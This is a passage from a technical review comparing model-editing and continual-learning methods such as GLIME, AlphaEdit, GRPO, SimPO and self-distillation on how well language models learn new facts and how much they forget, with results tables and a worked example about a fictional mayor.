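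| Method | Llama: MQuAKE | Llama: ZsRE | Qwen2.5-7B: MQuAKE | Qwen2.5-7B: ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 20.9% | 18.7% | 51.3% | 11.3% |
| GLIME | 37.9% | 13.3% | 36.4% | 9.3% |
| GRACE | 71.4% | 20.3% | 68.4% | 10.0% |

GLIME did worse than AlphaEdit in three of the four comparisons. The most serious gap is on Qwen with MQuAKE, although AlphaEdit also learned much less there, giving the new answer to 20.1% of the trained prompts compared with GLIME's 77.2%. GRACE taught the models almost nothing, but it left Llama's scores on five general benchmarks unchanged, so its locality is probably close to that of an unedited model. By that standard, the small gap on Qwen with ZsRE means little, but on MQuAKE GLIME seems to have made both models lose nearly half of their correct answers to unrelated questions.

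A model can evidently keep most of its benchmark performance while losing many individual facts. Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 53.2% to 48.6% after GLIME and 48.1% after AlphaEdit, though it fell to 17.1% after FT-L. Its score on school science questions fell from 80.2% to 77.2% with both GLIME and AlphaEdit.

Jung and colleagues also tested every combination of GLIME's three additions on Llama with MQuAKE:

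| Additions to the edit loss | Trained prompts | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Multiple choice | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| General pairs | 59.7% | 60.1% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 16.8% |
| Replay | 62.4% | 61.5% | 13.7% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Projection | 52.8% | 53.3% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Pairs and replay | 80.0% | 78.6% | 38.5% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
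| Pairs and projection | 65.7% | 63.3% | 32.6% | 53.1% | 9.6% |
| Replay and projection | 82.6% | 74.5% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| All three | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 63.3% | 18.4% |

Replay by itself preserved earlier updates but did not protect unrelated facts, since it trains only on edits. Training on the general pairs alone gave the best score on unrelated questions. An engineer who replays only past corrections may therefore still lose much of the model's other knowledge.

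When the multiple-choice score fell to 1.4% without general pairs, the model had probably stopped answering in the required format, since guessing among the four options would score 25%. Jung and colleagues instead take the fall as a sign that the model could not apply the edited knowledge. The general pairs may have helped mainly by preserving the answer format.

The experiment also did not test whether the anchor has to consist of preference pairs. Supervised training on the better responses alone might have worked as well. The researchers did not try the outdated answer as a rejected sample alongside the anchor either.

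In a longer run of 5,000 edits, GLIME's performance stayed fairly steady, while AlphaEdit's fell sharply after about 3,000. GLIME took 8.9 seconds per edit and AlphaEdit 16.4. The edited facts were unrelated to one another. Related edits, such as election results from neighbouring towns, could cause more interference.

### Training on the model's own answers

Preference pairs for facts are normally fixed before training starts. In on-policy training, the current model instead samples answers and is trained on them. Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO, an on-policy method, with supervised training on three tasks, using a small Qwen model and dozens of settings. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on six other benchmarks, while supervised training reached similar scores only with much larger losses on those benchmarks.

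GRPO differs from supervised training in using the model's own samples and in pushing down wrong answers. To find out which matters, the researchers compared four methods on science questions:

| | Answers fixed in advance | The model's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Supervised training: more forgetting | Reinforcing correct samples: less forgetting |
| Correct and wrong answers | SimPO: more forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

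Lowering the probability of wrong answers made little difference to forgetting, which is direct evidence against the idea that a rejected answer will by itself reduce side effects. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training, while the two methods that used the model's own samples caused less. The version of SimPO tested had no length averaging, so it resembles the contrastive part of CPO as much as it resembles the original SimPO.

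The explanation concerns drift, or how far training moves the model from its starting distribution. Suppose a model samples many answers and keeps only the correct ones. Of all distributions that give only correct answers, these follow the one closest to the model's own. For example, suppose the model's only correct answers are "The mayor of Norvale is Ivo Marchetti", with probability 0.004, and plain "Ivo Marchetti", with probability 0.001. Training on its correct samples keeps the four-to-one ratio between the two wordings, while training on a fixed set of bare names teaches it to use only the rarer one. The KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one is 5.3 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Most of the drift comes from learning the fact itself and is unavoidable, but the unfamiliar wording adds to it.

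On-policy sampling is a poor way to teach a model a new fact, because the model is unlikely to generate a fact it doesn't know. GRPO could not teach the secret codes for the same reason. The science questions in the comparison did not have this problem, because the model could already answer some of them.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its prompt. The student samples an answer and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for it. For Norvale, the teacher's prompt could include a news report on the election. Models trained this way learned new skills and knowledge better than models given supervised training, and forgot substantially less.

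Later results are less consistent. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a similar method, SDPO, struck a better balance than GRPO between learning and forgetting when trained on a programming task. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a succession of tasks and found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, because teacher and student reinforced each other's errors. They conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and reliable token by token. A teacher that copies a name from a news report should meet that condition more easily than one judging a long program, but monthly updates would resemble the succession of tasks on which SDPO did worse.

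The main question for CPO, ORPO and SimPO is whether fixed data can bring some of the same benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on answers from a GRPO-trained model caused as little forgetting as GRPO, and *Retaining by Doing* also reports reduced forgetting with such data. However, in the SDPO experiments, supervised training on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting and less learning than SDPO. The teacher had extra information in its prompt, so its answers may have been further from what the student would write.

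Sampling only the rejected answer from the model, as KDPO does, probably isn't enough, because the chosen answer still comes from outside the model. An engineer could instead give the model the news report, ask it who Norvale's mayor is, and use its response as the chosen answer if it names Marchetti. This would remove avoidable differences in wording without relying on chance to produce the right name. A high learning rate would still be unsafe. In Meng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the model had written both answers in every pair and still lost 21 points in mathematics at the highest rate.
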